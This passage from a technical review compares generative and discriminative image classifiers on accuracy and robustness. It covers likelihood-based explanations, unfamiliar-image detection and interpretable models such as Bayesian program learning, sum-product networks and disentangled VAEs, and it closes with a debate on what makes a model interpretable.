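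However, these vision transformers were weaker than the ResNets in the earlier study. The class-balanced ResNet reached 68.9% on CelebA's worst group, more than RandAR-L, and the ordinary ResNet reached 27.5% on FMoW, about the same as RandAR-L. Vision transformers often need more data than convolutional networks when trained from scratch, and FMoW has only about 77,000 training images. The apparent advantage of generative training can therefore depend heavily on which discriminative network it is compared with.

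On Camelyon17 the two studies disagree outright about diffusion classifiers:

| Study | Classifier | Training hospitals | New hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Kumar and Pathak | ResNet | 95.2% | 78.3% |
| Li, Kumar and Pathak | Diffusion (U-Net) | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| Sudakov and colleagues | Vision transformer, B and L | 94.6%, 95.4% | 58.1%, 53.8% |
| Sudakov and colleagues | Diffusion (DiT), B and L | 99.2%, 99.5% | 58.6%, 52.5% |
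| Sudakov and colleagues | RandAR, B and L | 99.2%, 99.6% | 78.3%, 76.3% |

The test has equal numbers of healthy and tumour patches, so guessing would score 50%. One diffusion classifier transferred well to the new hospital. Another scored higher on the familiar hospitals but did hardly better than guessing on the new one.

The two studies differ most obviously in their networks. Li, Kumar and Pathak used a U-Net, which is built largely from convolutions, and Sudakov and colleagues used a transformer. Among the discriminative networks, the convolutional ResNets also scored about 20 points or more above the vision transformers, so the architecture may matter more here than the objective. The studies also used different learning rates and altered the training images differently.

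Overfitting to the training hospitals is another possible cause. Li, Kumar and Pathak found that a smaller diffusion model did much better on the new hospital than one 5.5 times as large. In the later study, the smaller version of each classifier in the table also did better on the new hospital. Both teams chose when to stop training by accuracy on the training hospitals, which does not reveal this kind of overfitting.

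Accuracy on Camelyon17 also varies unusually widely. Miller and colleagues found that discriminative models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on the new hospital. The spread remained wide after they averaged ten training runs of each model, and strong changes to the training images narrowed it but did not eliminate it. Both 90.8% and 52.5% fall within that range. A credible comparison would need many runs of each classifier, with the same architecture and the same changes to the training images for both.

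## What a generative classifier's likelihoods explain

The accurate generative classifiers compared so far lack readable parts, but they produce likelihoods. Researchers have turned these likelihoods into plots, heatmaps and warnings about unfamiliar images, but have rarely tested whether these outputs help people.

### Plotting a decision

Mackowiak and colleagues made the most varied attempt to explain decisions, using their ImageNet flow. To show a decision, they draw the centres of the two most probable classes as points on a horizontal line, each inside a circle that covers most of its class. The image is a third point. An image where the circles overlap fits both classes, while one halfway between the centres but far above both circles fits neither. Class probabilities alone would not distinguish these cases.

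They illustrate this with four photographs but do not measure how often such plots identify the real cause of uncertainty. The plots also leave out most of the information. The flow describes an image with 150,528 numbers, but a plot shows distances only in the low-dimensional space that contains the centres of the five most probable classes. An image could therefore lie inside a circle and still be very unusual in other directions.

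Mackowiak and colleagues also fine-tuned the flow on a simpler problem with ten classes, such as goldfish, ambulance and golf ball, and forced all ten centres to lie in one plane. A single drawing can then show every boundary between classes. This version was 90% accurate, but they do not report the accuracy without the restriction, so the restriction's effect on accuracy is unknown.

The distances between centres also show which classes the flow treats as similar. If two centres are 2 units apart, the less likely of the two classes gets a probability of 16% on average. At 1.5 units it gets 22%, and for "tabby cat" and "tiger cat" it gets about 20%. People can use these distances to see in advance which classes the flow will often confuse, if real images spread around the centres as the model assumes.

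The last layer of a ResNet has a set of weights for each class, and people could compare those too, although Mackowiak and colleagues argue that an ordinary network has no comparable map. Nobody has tested which comparison agrees better with human judgements of similarity.

### Heatmaps that add up to the prediction

The flow can also divide a prediction among the regions of an image. Just before its last step, it represents the image as a grid of 7 × 7 cells. The squared distance to a class centre is the sum of the squared distances in the cells, so with equal priors

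log p(y|x) = −½ Σ d_k(y)² − S

where d_k(y) is the distance in cell k, and S is the same for every class. A heatmap shows each cell's share of the total. In one of the examples, a bird's head favours "limpkin", a wading bird, while its feathers point more towards an eagle or a vulture.

These maps break down the output exactly, whereas many saliency methods only approximate a breakdown. However, S does not belong to any particular cell, so dividing it among the cells requires a choice. Mackowiak and colleagues chose a division that made the differences between classes easy to see, and this choice partly determines how the maps look. Subtracting one class's map from another's would avoid the problem, because S cancels.

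A ResNet allows a similar breakdown. It averages a grid of 7 × 7 cells, then computes each class score as a weighted sum, so every cell contributes a definite amount to the score. Exact heatmaps are therefore not unique to generative classifiers. Mackowiak and colleagues show their heatmaps only as examples and do not test them against a ResNet's.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

Mackowiak and colleagues measured how well the flow detects corrupted photographs. Their test flags unusually low or high likelihoods. They scored it by the chance, in per cent, that a random corrupted photograph has a more unusual likelihood than a random ordinary one.

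The average of 73.6 for the flow with β = 2 hides large differences:

| Corruption | Detection score |
|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 98.5 |
| Fog | 96.5 |
| Changed contrast | 95.2 |
| Defocus blur | 87.8 |
| Pixelation | 61.0 |
| JPEG compression | 51.2 |
| Changed brightness | 44.1 |
| Frost | 43.2 |
| Snow | 30.9 |

Guessing would score 50, so photographs with added snow looked more normal than ordinary ones. Two opposite effects on the likelihood may be cancelling out. When Mackowiak and colleagues built adversarial examples to escape detection, the altered images contained noise, which lowers the likelihood, but had less contrast, which raises it, so they looked typical overall. Snow adds specks and whitens the picture, so it may escape detection in the same way.

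The study shows that the flow can detect some corruptions, but not that it detects them better than a ResNet, for which it gives no detection score. Other methods can flag unfamiliar images for discriminative networks. The corrupted photographs still showed objects from the training classes, so detecting them is a different task from recognising that an object belongs to no known class, as in Ting's example of Finnish.

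The flow was less overconfident than ResNet-50. When the networks were at least 99.7% confident, the ResNet was wrong about 2.0% of the time and the flow with β = 2 about 1.2%. But the flow trained only on labels was wrong about 1.5% of the time, so most of the improvement did not require modelling the images. Mackowiak and colleagues suspect the arrangement of the class centres helps. They also softened the training labels slightly for the flow, which usually reduces overconfidence.

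On corrupted photographs, every version of the flow made more errors than the ResNet, even after adjustment for their different accuracy on clean ones. An adversarial attacker had to change an image about twice as much to fool the flow as to fool the ResNet. But once fooled, the flow with β = 2 was almost 100% confident in the wrong class, while the ResNet was 67% confident. The flow's detection score for adversarial images was 77, but it fell to 37 when the attacker also tried to avoid detection. A person who trusted the flow's confidence and its warnings could therefore be badly misled.

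### Token-wise mutual information

An autoregressive classifier allows a more detailed explanation, because it gives every token its own probability. Chen and colleagues compare each token's probability with and without the class label:

log [ p(token | earlier tokens, y) / p(token | earlier tokens) ]

They call this token-wise mutual information. It is positive if the label makes the token more probable and negative if less probable. Computing it for all tokens takes only two passes through the network, one with the label and one without.

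To explain why the classifier chose one class over another, one subtracts the second class's values from the first's. Here is a made-up example with three tokens from a photograph of a little blue heron:

| Part of the image | Probability given "heron" | Probability given "goose" | Probability with no label | Value for "heron" | Value for "goose" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neck | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 1.39 | −0.22 | 1.61 |
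| Feathers | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.18 | −1.20 | 1.39 |
| Water | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The differences add up to 2.90. With equal priors, that makes the odds about 18 to 1 in favour of "heron", exactly what the classifier would calculate from these tokens. The feathers hardly stand out in the heron's own map because many other birds have similar ones, but they matter in the comparison because they are unlikely on a goose.

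The difference column shows the weight of evidence, an old statistical quantity. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, argue that it suits human explanation because people usually explain why one thing happened instead of another. It also keeps the evidence separate from the prior. A fever can double the odds that a patient has flu, whether flu is common or rare that month.

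However, each token's credit depends on the order in which the model reads the tokens. In the earlier spam example, the word "prize" appeared in two identical columns. A correct model would give the first copy it read a weight of 1.10 and the second a weight of 0, because the second adds nothing new. Reading the columns in reverse would swap the weights without changing the classification. Similarly, in an image, a coarse token that shows a heron's outline can reduce the credit given to later, finer tokens that show the same outline.

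### Insertion and deletion tests

Chen and colleagues tested their maps with two standard scores. For the insertion score, they started with no tokens, added them from the highest-rated to the lowest, and tracked the probability of the correct class. The score is the area under that curve, so it is high if a few top-rated tokens make the class probable. For the deletion score, they started with all the tokens and removed the highest-rated first. A low deletion score is better, because removing important tokens should quickly lower the probability.

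The heron example has only two classes, so the probability of "heron" starts at 50%. Adding the neck raises it to 83%, and adding the feathers raises it to 95%. A poor map that put the water first and the neck last would give 48%, then 78%, and reach 95% only at the end.

Chen and colleagues compared their maps with two widely used methods. LIME hides random sets of tokens and fits a simple linear model to the resulting changes in the output. SHAP estimates how much each token changes the output on average when it joins different sets of other tokens. The results on 100 ImageNet classes were:

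| Model and score | LIME | SHAP | Token-wise mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, insertion (higher is better) | 0.979 | 0.853 | 0.845 |
| Before fine-tuning, deletion (lower is better) | 0.192 | 0.432 | 0.346 |
| After fine-tuning, insertion | 0.939 | 0.902 | 0.944 |
| After fine-tuning, deletion | 0.614 | 0.746 | 0.605 |

Token-wise mutual information was the best method on both scores for the fine-tuned model, but only by 0.005 and 0.009. Before fine-tuning, LIME was clearly better on both. All three methods had worse deletion scores after fine-tuning, and token-wise mutual information scored best on deletion only because LIME's score worsened so much.

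Chen and colleagues calculated each token's log-likelihood once, with the whole image present, and then left some of these values out of the sum. This avoids giving the network unnatural inputs, but it means the test measures only how well a map ranks the terms of the sum. It doesn't show how the classifier would respond to a different picture, because if the heron's neck were really missing, the network would also assign different probabilities to the tokens that follow.

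The test doesn't involve people either, so a map could get an excellent score by highlighting scattered tokens that mean nothing to anyone. Even a clear map might not let a reader predict the classifier's next mistake. The comparison also doesn't show that generative classifiers are easier to explain than CNNs, because Chen and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP only to their own model, although both methods work on CNNs too.

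### Similar classes and changing maps

Maps are often least informative when two classes are easy to confuse, which is when they are most needed. Sudakov and colleagues mapped the tokens that favoured one class over another in RandAR. When the model confused similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, the maps were often harder to interpret, because the same object can have a high likelihood under both labels. Chen and colleagues had the same difficulty with hens and cocks, and with chihuahuas and toy terriers. Their maps could highlight sensible regions for both classes even though the final answer was wrong.

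The maps worked better on photographs with several objects. One photograph labelled "modem" also contained a laptop, and the classifier predicted "laptop". A map can help developers by showing that the classifier responded to the wrong object.

RandAR's maps also change with the method of estimating the likelihood. Using a single random order tends to highlight small parts of an object, while averaging over 20 orders shows more of its shape. The averaged classifier is more accurate, so its maps may be more useful too. But someone who saw only a map from one order might conclude that the classifier had recognised a bird by its beak, when other orders would have highlighted the wings.

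### What the maps leave out

A map shows where the evidence for a class is, but not what the evidence consists of. In the heron example, the label "heron" makes the neck token four times as probable. The reason could be the neck's colour, its curve or a detail that no person would notice. A large network whose parts have no known meaning computes these probabilities, so the classifier has no structural interpretability.

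Location alone can still expose some shortcuts. If a classifier recognised a hospital by the metal token on its X-rays, a good map would highlight the token. The map would be much less helpful if the classifier relied on the hospital's scanner making every image slightly darker, because the evidence would be spread over the whole picture.

Diffusion models can show what would have to change in an image for it to fit a different label. In *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty*, Favero, Saremi and colleagues (2025) add noise to a medical image and have the model restore it under a different label. In their examples, a melanoma becomes a harmless-looking mole, and a chest X-ray loses signs of fluid around the lungs. Subtracting the restored image from the original shows where they differ.

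These pictures are easier to read than a grid of scores, but they come from a separate calculation from the diagnosis. The classifier makes the diagnosis by comparing errors over 501 noisy versions of the image. The picture is generated in 256 steps, with a setting that deliberately exaggerates the effect of the label, so it may show changes that had little influence on the diagnosis. Favero and colleagues present only examples of these pictures.

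They did measure whether the classifier's uncertainty is useful. Each of the 501 noisy versions counts as one vote for a class, and a close vote means an uncertain diagnosis. When they set aside the 45% of cases with the closest votes, a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion's accuracy on the remaining cases rose from 94.8% to 100% for skin images and from 85.0% to 95% for chest X-rays. The votes could help a clinic decide which cases need a doctor, although nearly half would at this threshold. They did not run the same test with a CNN's class probabilities, which can also identify uncertain cases.

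### Do the explanations help people?

No published study seems to have tested whether likelihood-based explanations help people understand a deep generative image classifier. The closest experiments either tested such explanations on another kind of model or used a similar model but explained it differently.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues asked ten machine-learning practitioners to use weights of evidence to explain a random forest that sorted news articles into six categories. Most answered the questions successfully after a tutorial of about 40 minutes, but seven struggled with prior probabilities, and two gave wrong answers because they confused negative evidence with negative feature values. The study had no comparison group, so it shows that experts can use such explanations but not that these explanations work better than other kinds.

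In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) showed people the evidence for and against each possible answer, again using weights of evidence. People made more accurate decisions this way than when they received a recommendation or an ordinary explanation, and they relied on the system less. They were also slightly more likely than people who received recommendations to ignore the system when it was right. These results are encouraging for the format, but people can make better decisions without understanding how the model works.

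The closest experiment with images is by Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*. They trained an invertible network to distinguish two kinds of cartoon animal that are made of blocks and differ in leg position. They also made colour and block shape partly predictive of the kind of animal, and checked that the network used them. Participants judged which of five attributes the network used.

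One group saw counterfactuals, in which an animal gradually changes until the network assigns it to the other class. Another group saw only a grid of ordinary images sorted by the network's output. The network classifies with a linear formula rather than Bayes' rule, but the difference is small here because a flow like that of Mackowiak and colleagues also has a linear boundary in its internal space when there are two classes of equal width, and could produce the same kind of counterfactual.

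| Attribute | Did it matter? | Correct answers with counterfactuals | Correct answers with the image grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 100.0% | 85.9% |
| Colour | Yes | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Background | No | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Posture | No | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| All five | – | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The overall difference was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals helped people notice the legs and the colour, but the background colour also shifted slightly as the animals changed, and 12 participants wrongly took this as a sign that the background mattered. A third group, who saw highlighted regions that a program had grouped into "concepts", gave 32% correct answers, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

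Sixt and colleagues used artificial images with two classes, so counterfactuals might help either more or less with real photographs. But the plain grid, which helped about as much as counterfactuals, needs only a classifier's outputs, so people could make one just as easily for a CNN.

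## Accuracy of generative models with readable parts

Researchers use heatmaps and counterfactual images to try to explain networks whose parts have no known meaning. Some generative models need less explaining because their designers chose in advance what the parts would represent, such as a pen stroke or a piece of an outline. These models provide the most direct evidence of how being both generative and interpretable affects accuracy, but most of the experiments use handwriting or very small images.

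### Characters as pen strokes

Bayesian program learning (BPL) treats a handwritten character as a short program for moving a pen. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum introduced it in *Human-level Concept Learning Through Probabilistic Program Induction* (2015). The model produces an image in four steps:

1. Choose a number of strokes, and build each stroke from a library of simple pen movements.
2. Choose where each stroke starts relative to the earlier ones, for example at the end of the previous stroke or partway along it.
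3. Vary the movements slightly, as a person's hand would, to get one particular drawing.
4. Turn the path of the pen into ink on a grid of pixels.

The probability of the whole process is

p(program) × p(drawing | program) × p(image | drawing)

A person can check each part. For example, if the model parses a plus sign as one looping stroke, the mistake is visible in the list of strokes.

Lake and colleagues tested BPL on one-shot classification. People and models saw a new image and had to find the same character among 20 from an unfamiliar alphabet, with only one example of each. Guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. For each example, BPL searches for a few programs that probably produced it, then asks how well those programs explain the new image:

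p(new image | example) ≈ Σ w_k p(new image | program k)

Here w_k is the probability of program k given the example. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the example being two crossing lines and 0.3 to it being a single zigzag. If the new image has a relative likelihood of 10 under the first program and 1 under the second, the character's score is 7.3. The classifier computes this score for all 20 characters and picks the highest, so it is a generative classifier that learns each class from a single image.

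| Classifier | One-shot error |
|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% |
| People | 4.5% |
| CNN trained to compare pairs of images | 8.0% |
| BPL with its learned settings disrupted | 11.0% |
| Ordinary CNN | 13.5% |
| BPL limited to one stroke per character | 14.0% |

The last row suggests that the readable structure helped accuracy. When Lake and colleagues stopped the model from combining strokes, its error more than quadrupled. The assumption that characters are built from strokes is strong but nearly correct for handwriting, so it reduces estimation error without adding much approximation error.

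The comparison with the CNNs was not quite even, though. BPL learned its library from recordings of people drawing characters in 30 other alphabets, which included the order and direction of the strokes, while the CNNs learned only from the finished images.

Neural networks have since achieved error rates below 3.3%. In *Attentive Recurrent Comparators* (2017), Shyam, Gupta and Dukkipati reached 1.5% with a network that alternates between small parts of the two images it is comparing, but they trained it on a larger set of characters, including new ones made by altering existing ones. In a 2019 progress report, *The Omniglot Challenge*, Lake and colleagues reported an error of 13.7% for prototypical networks, a popular method for learning from few examples, when trained on only the original training alphabets. That is no better than the CNN of 2015, so whether BPL or neural networks are more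 accurate depends heavily on the training data.

In *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling*, Feinman and Lake (2020) kept the strokes but let neural networks learn how one stroke tends to follow another, which removed many of BPL's hand-designed assumptions. The model's error was 5.7%, still lower than that of the 2015 CNNs. A person can read its strokes, but not the networks that choose them.

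### Outlines that bend without breaking

The recursive cortical network relies on a different assumption, that people recognise many objects by their outlines. George, Lehrach and colleagues (2017) described the network in *A Generative Vision Model that Trains with High Data Efficiency and Breaks Text-based CAPTCHAs*. CAPTCHAs are the distorted strings of letters that websites have used to tell people from programs.

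The network builds the outline of a letter from short edges, which combine into corners and curves and then into the whole letter. Each part can shift a little, so one model of an "A" fits many distorted versions. Parts that moved independently would break the outline, so the network links neighbouring parts and allows only shifts that keep the line continuous.

Suppose each part can move one step left, stay in place or move one step right, and neighbours may differ by at most one step. Two neighbouring parts then have 7 permitted arrangements instead of 9. For ten parts in a row, the number falls from 59,049 to 8,119. This limit on neighbours rules out most broken outlines but still allows a great deal of bending.

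The network reads an image with a quick upward pass that proposes letters, followed by a downward pass that checks which combination best explains all the lines. Overlapping letters compete for the same edges. This is a form of generative classification, because the network chooses the letters under which the image is most probable.

George and colleagues' generative network solved 66.6% of reCAPTCHA strings after learning from a few clean examples of each character. They contrast it with a CNN that learned from about 2.3 million labelled images and was more accurate on strings with the usual spacing, reading 89.9% of them. The CNN's accuracy fell to 38.4% when the letters were 15% further apart and to 7% when they were 25% further apart, although wider spacing makes letters easier for people to read. The CNN had apparently learned more about this style of puzzle than about letters.

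The recursive cortical network had an error rate of 7.3% on the one-shot test that Lake and colleagues designed. It was less accurate than BPL, but it learned from images alone, so it is fairer to compare with the ordinary CNN. It made about half as many errors as that CNN.

Letters suit a model of outlines because their colour and texture rarely matter. In photographs, however, a tabby cat and a tiger cat have nearly the same outline and differ mostly in their fur. Nobody seems to have published an ImageNet accuracy for the recursive cortical network, so its results are weak evidence of how well such a model would classify ordinary photographs.

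### Sum-product networks

A sum-product network, a kind of probabilistic circuit, builds the probability of an input from simple distributions using only two operations (Poon and Domingos, 2011, *Sum-Product Networks*). A product node multiplies distributions over separate sets of variables, and a sum node takes a weighted average of several distributions. The network makes no assumptions about strokes or outlines.

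One of their examples has two yes-or-no variables, here called A and B, and three alternatives:

| Alternative | Weight | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The probability that both are true is

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.168

If B is unobserved, leaving out its factors gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.69 for A alone. Larger networks nest more sums and products inside each alternative, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of links.

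This gives exact likelihoods, so a classifier built this way avoids a problem with VAEs, whose bounds are looser for some classes than for others. However, it restricts the form of the model. Poon and Domingos point out that many distributions would need an impractically large network, and that only experiments can show whether this matters for real problems.

Each sum node in such a network acts as a hidden variable whose values are its alternatives. The probability of each alternative is easy to follow, but the network doesn't show what the alternatives represent. In the example, when A and B are both true, alternative 1 is responsible with a probability of 0.09/0.168, or 54%.

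In their survey *Sum-product networks*, París, Sánchez-Cauce and Díez (2020) compare these models with Bayesian networks, where each node is a variable and links show which variables depend on each other. They find dependencies harder to read in a sum-product network. Experts can also build a Bayesian network from what they know about causes, which was not possible for sum-product networks, though people can sometimes arrange one by hand into parts and subparts.

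### Accuracy on images

In the best-known result on photographs, a 2012 sum-product network by Gens and Domingos classified 84% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. París and colleagues describe this as one of the highest scores of its time and note that deep networks had since reached 99.3%.

However, Gens and Domingos trained the network discriminatively in *Discriminative Learning of Sum-Product Networks*, so the 84% does not measure the accuracy of a generative classifier. They also gave the network features that another algorithm had extracted from small patches of the images, which makes the result closer to those of the VAEs that used VGG16's features than to that of a model of raw pixels.

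París and colleagues also cite a later design, the random tensorized sum-product network, as comparable to deep networks on MNIST and other image datasets. Its developers, Peharz and colleagues, reported 98.2% accuracy on MNIST, against 98.3% for an ordinary neural network. On Fashion-MNIST, which has small greyscale pictures of clothing, the figures were 89.5% and 90.8%. But these sum-product networks were also trained discriminatively, and the neural networks were fully connected networks, which usually classify images less accurately than CNNs.

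The model's name includes "random" because Peharz and colleagues divided the pixels at random instead of looking for a meaningful way to divide the image into parts. They repeated this several times and combined the results. The survey calls the model interpretable because it defines probabilities and copes well with missing inputs, but a random group of pixels means nothing to a person.

In one experiment in the survey, Stelzner and colleagues started with a system that represents an image as several objects in different places and uses a VAE to model the objects. They replaced the VAE with sum-product networks, which made the system about ten times faster and slightly more accurate. The networks only had to model individual objects, while a simple readable structure represented the number of objects and their positions.

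### What faster software changed

Sum-product networks are a good test of the claim that poor software holds interpretable models back, because their own software has improved greatly. Graphics processors are fast when they apply the same operation to large blocks of numbers. A sum-product network has many small sums and products with irregular links between them, so early programs left most of the processor idle.

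*Einsum Networks* (Peharz and colleagues, 2020) combined large numbers of the arithmetic operations in a probabilistic circuit into one. This made the circuits up to 100 times faster and reduced their memory use by up to the same factor. It also made it possible to train them on photographs of house numbers and faces that had been too demanding for earlier software. *Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Liu, Ahmed and Van den Broeck, 2024) introduced PyJuice, a library that trained large circuits 10 to 100 times faster than existing systems and used between a fifth and a half of the memory, which allowed still larger models.

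Circuits also came to fit natural images better, partly because of software. In *Understanding the Distillation Process from Deep Generative Models to Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (2023), Liu and colleagues used a deep generative model to guide a circuit's training. The circuit reached 4.06 bits per dimension on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, only 0.34 worse than a strong diffusion model.

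It is much less clear that the circuits also became more accurate, because these papers report speed and likelihood but not how well the circuits classify photographs. Better likelihoods are weak evidence of better classification, because the label affects them so little. The remaining gap to the diffusion model is about 1,040 bits per image, roughly a hundred times the number of bits that knowing the label could save.

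Better tooling therefore removed an obstacle to building larger circuits and probably to fitting the data better. It is still unknown whether it also removed the obstacle to accuracy. Someone could find out with fairly little effort by training one of the new large circuits with labels and comparing it with a CNN on CIFAR-10.

### VAEs with nameable hidden variables

The hidden variables of an ordinary VAE rarely match a property a person would name. One variable may affect both the thickness and the slant of a digit. Researchers call a model disentangled if each variable controls a single property, and they usually try to achieve this by changing the training objective.

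A common method, the β-VAE, multiplies the ELBO's penalty by a number β greater than 1. This pushes the model to store less in its hidden variables and to keep them independent, but it can make classification less accurate. In the earlier example of a handwritten 4, the ordinary ELBO was 3 higher for "4" than for "9". With β = 4, the scores are −6 − (4 × 15) = −66 for "4" and −10 − (4 × 14) = −66 for "9", a tie. Retraining would change these numbers, and a classifier could use the ordinary ELBO after training, so the example shows only that such a conflict is possible.

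The largest test is *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets with known properties, such as shape and size. They then trained ordinary classifiers to predict these properties from the models' hidden variables, using between 10 and 10,000 labelled examples.

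More disentangled models gave more accurate predictions on some datasets but not on others, and disentanglement did not reliably reduce the number of labelled examples a classifier needed. The study therefore found no general loss of accuracy from readable variables, but no dependable gain either. These results are indirect evidence about generative classifiers, because the final classifiers were discriminative and the images were much simpler than those in ImageNet.

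Locatello and colleagues also proved that a model cannot learn disentangled variables from unlabelled images without further assumptions. For example, a VAE might have two independent hidden variables with the same bell-shaped distribution, one for size and one for position. A second VAE could use their sum and their difference instead, each divided by √2, with the decoder adjusted to match. Its variables would also be independent and bell-shaped, and it would assign exactly the same probability to every image, but each variable would mix size and position.

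If we made this change for every class, the classifier's predictions would stay the same. Using readable variables does not reduce accuracy in this case, but training for likelihood does not favor them, so something else is needed to select them, such as human labels.

In *Discovering Interpretable Representations for Both Deep Generative and Discriminative Models*, Adel, Ghahramani and Weller (2018) accept that a VAE trained for both interpretability and fit will typically fit the data less well than one trained for fit alone. They therefore train an ordinary VAE first and then add an "interpretable lens", an invertible network that converts the VAE's hidden variables into new ones. They use a few images labelled with properties such as the thickness of a digit to train the lens so that these properties depend linearly on the new variables.

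Because the conversion is invertible, anyone can recover the original variables exactly, and the VAE reconstructs images as well as before. The same lens can be applied to a hidden layer of a discriminative network without changing the network's accuracy. But the lens only re-expresses what the model has already computed. It can itself contain a complicated network, so a person may be able to read a digit's thickness from one new variable without being able to follow how the original variables produced it. It also provides named variables only for properties that somebody has labelled.

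Adel and colleagues propose a second model, which learns the readable variables and fits the images at the same time. This can make the variables more interpretable, but may make the reconstructions worse.

### Do the labels do the explaining?

Even when a small model is readable, a larger one of the same kind may not be. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, Wentworth (2022) makes the stronger claim that much of the apparent readability comes from the names people attach to a model's parts.

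His example is a well-known Bayesian network in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The names of the variables make the network look easy to understand, but the calculations do not use them. The same network could describe how the season affects someone's sleep and their work the next day. If we replace the names with random strings, the model works exactly as before, but we no longer know what it is about.

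Wentworth takes interpretability to be the connection between a model's parts and things in the world. Checking that a node labelled "tree" responds to trees is as hard as checking that a neuron does. A learned model starts without labels, and a label that someone adds later could be wrong. The sum-product network above has this problem on a small scale, because its three alternatives have weights and probabilities but no names.

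Alex Khripin, a commenter on the post, objected to this definition. A hand-written program that detects trees by looking for green pixels is unreliable, but Khripin considers it interpretable because anyone who reads it can predict that it will fail in autumn. Wentworth replied that it isn't interpretable, because the part that supposedly represents trees does not track them. They disagree partly about what "interpretable" means. Khripin's definition is more useful for predicting a classifier's mistakes, and by that definition a readable structure helps even when the labels are imperfect.

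Steven Byrnes agreed with the main point of the post but thought its title was too strong, because the number of unlabelled parts matters. If a probabilistic model solves a problem with 5 unlabelled parameters and a deep network needs 5,000, the probabilistic model is clearly easier to interpret. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, people will understand neither model. Another commenter doubted that flexible probabilistic models would need far fewer parameters, except where people already understand the process well or the data are too noisy to support a complex model.

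Another objection is that a Bayesian network combines its parts by a known inference procedure, while a deep network can carry out almost any calculation. Wentworth partly accepted this. He wrote that it would be great progress if researchers found that a neural network was running a known inference procedure on some huge Bayesian network, even if the Bayesian network itself remained hard to read. Someone who builds a Bayesian network knows the inference procedure from the start.

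Tan Zhi-Xuan, who works on probabilistic programming, was more optimistic. In models such as BPL, the designers choose what kinds of parts are possible, so people can follow a learned program's structure even before its parts have good names. Language models might then name the parts, as they already rename uninformative variables in code. Byrnes replied that this works for a toy model of handwriting but may fail for a model of the whole world, which could be a billion times more complicated. Tan Zhi-Xuan pointed to large models that people understand collectively, such as the Unity game engine and epidemic simulators. However, people wrote those by hand, and the dispute is about models learned from data.

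Explaining large networks after training is not yet a substitute for using models with readable parts. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-standing focus on fully explaining large networks and towards work likely to help safety within 18 months.

Tan Zhi-Xuan also suggested that the loss in capability depends on the domain, and that readable models may do worse at low-level visual patterns but not at objects made of distinct parts, such as furniture. The experiments fit this idea. BPL made fewer errors than people on characters, which consist of strokes, while VAEs with few hidden variables failed on the pixels of CIFAR-10.

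But the two tests also differ in the amount of data: the character test allows one example per class, while CIFAR-10 provides 5,000. Restricting a model helps most when data are scarce, so BPL's advantage might shrink with more examples even for characters. Telling the two explanations apart would require testing a readable generative model and a CNN on both kinds of image with the same range of training set sizes, which nobody seems to have done.
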